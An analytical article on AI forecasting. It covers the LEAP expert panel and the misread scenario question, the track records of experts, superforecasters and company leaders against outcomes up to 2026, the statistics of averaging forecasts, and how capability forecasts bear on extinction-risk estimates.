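The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But about 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

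The same survey asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if so. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The institute's heading calls this a forecast of AGI "by 2050", but the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

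Respondents also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. When the survey opened, the testing group METR put the figure at 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

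In LEAP's public sample, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's 2024 survey. The sample consists largely of people who had been keen participants in earlier studies, so it may not represent the views of Americans in general well.

### Three scenarios for 2030

One of LEAP's most quoted results came from a question that many readers, and probably some respondents, misunderstood. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels and no human freelance software engineer can outperform it. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

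The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the answer is a share of votes, not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

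Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

and 26% is the best answer under a squared-error rule. But she might enter 10%, because that is the likeliest result, or 20%, because she took the question to be about her own view. Even if she was sure that the panel would be unanimous and right, the average share would match her own 20%, but the likeliest result would be 0%.

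The question was worded oddly because nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid". The institute planned to settle the question by asking the panel, which lets it reward accurate answers. Asking panellists what they themselves expected would have been clearer but impossible to score, so it would have been best to ask both questions.

In early December 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show which question people thought they were answering. One superforecaster on the panel has said he misread the question.

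Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected AI to stagnate had to treat this as the closest match, and reading it may have raised their idea of what was normal. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Progress since then has made the scenario look less ambitious, at least outside robotics. In the scenario, AI also rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, which is no longer true in maths.

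Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's summary of a later survey left out nuance in the full report. The survey asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since its business is superforecasting.

### The record so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is a LEAP panellist, and his own forecasts mostly underestimated progress too.

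Epoch AI reviewed a separate set of forecasts for 2025, which the website AI Digest had collected from 421 volunteers. Most were early in their careers and worried about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table combines results from the two reviews with the LEAP forecasts. Revenue figures are annualised.

| What people forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
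|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 40% | 41% |
| Score on professional hacking contests, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Score on real software problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 88% | 81% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
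| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI advanced faster in maths than almost everyone expected. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, and the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

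Some forecasts were accurate or too high. The AI Digest volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a longer record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. On three AI benchmarks and the date of AI's first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

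Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Neither the typical specialist nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple forecast that recent trends would continue.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had produced the earlier result that AI experts predict no differently from anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

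### When averaging helps

In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares don't. If b is the shared error, s is the typical size of each person's separate error, and n is the number of people, then the typical error of their average is

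√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a group's forecasts of a test score share an error of 10 points, and each person's separate error is typically 20 points. One forecast will typically be off by 22 points and the average of 25 forecasts by 11, but the average of a thousand will still be off by 10.

People who have read the same background material are likely to share errors. The AI Digest volunteers saw a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for AI company revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that with the right figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains some but not most of the error. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which almost nobody expected.

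LEAP had a similar problem, because it told panellists that AI assisted with 2% of working hours and a later version of the source put the figure at about 4.1%. The report uses the later figure, so it describes the forecast of 18% by 2030 as a fourfold rise, although it was a ninefold rise from the figure the panellists were given. If they chose their forecast as a multiple of the starting figure, they would have forecast about 37% had they been given the later one.

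Todd suggests that forecasters also share the error of expecting benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each year. Progress on many benchmarks looks slow when scores are low, and a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that assume constant gains will be too low, and surveying more people who make the same assumption won't correct the error.

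Adding weaker forecasters can even make an average worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. The ten best programs combined scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, practically a tie. All 274 programs combined scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

### Why company leaders did well

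If Todd is right, the most accurate group also had the most money at stake. The leaders of AI companies have to attract investors and customers, so they have a reason to promise rapid progress whether or not they expect it.

The comparison is loose because leaders mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, without probabilities or rules for settling them. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tally of prominent predictions, counts misses for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk on what AI would do by or in 2025. Both assessments can be right because a prediction that comes true nine months late is a miss on the tally but is still more accurate than one that put an event four years too late. The leaders' boldest claim,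 that AI will match or surpass people at nearly everything by some date between 2026 and 2029, is still mostly unresolved.

The most obvious explanation for the executives' success is inside knowledge, since they see models months before release and know how much computing power they have bought. The LEAP panel provides weak evidence that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, industry staff on the panel should have expected much faster progress than economists did, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups. The evidence is weak because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading companies, and few of those 20 can have known what a chief executive knows.

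Luck could also explain much of this, because people who always expect fast progress will be accurate whenever progress is fast. In the tournament, specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. For example, specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. If AI progress had slowed in 2025, as many people expected, the company leaders' forecasts might have been as inaccurate as the specialists' hydrogen forecasts.

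Leaders also control some of what they forecast. A chief executive who predicts a new model by the autumn is partly announcing a plan, and a company can train its models for a particular benchmark. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. OpenAI raised three of the ratings and dropped the fourth category. An OpenAI executive might have forecast these changes well without being a good judge of danger.

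Inside knowledge should make leaders worth listening to about the coming year or so, and control should help them forecast their own products. Neither would help much with forecasting unemployment or cures for diseases, and luck wouldn't help with any future forecast. The record is still too short to tell how much each contributed, but people without the same financial stake did well too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters who warn about AI rather than sell it, was among the most accurate by Todd's count, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion at that time.

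### From capabilities to extinction

The tournament gives little support for the idea that forecasters who were right about maths benchmarks are probably right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, but only a few of those questions were about AI, so a real connection could have gone unnoticed. Among the AI Digest volunteers, people who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later.

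Extinction also depends on factors that benchmark forecasters can ignore, including how governments react and whether companies can control what they build. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a well-known older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical forecasts held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are still a reason to doubt their low estimate of the risk, which was 0.38% by 2100 in the tournament. A simple calculation shows how far the doubt goes:

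risk = (chance of very advanced AI by 2100) × (chance that it causes extinction)

Suppose a sceptic put the first chance at 50% and the second at 0.8%, for an overall risk of 0.4%. If recent progress convinces her that very advanced AI is certain, the risk doubles to 0.8%. To reach the AI specialists' median of 3%, she would also have to raise the second chance nearly fourfold. Faster progress may justify raising it somewhat, because there would be less time to make AI safe. But even getting every benchmark forecast wrong would not show that her estimate of the second chance is wrong, and none of the forecasts scored so far has tested that estimate.
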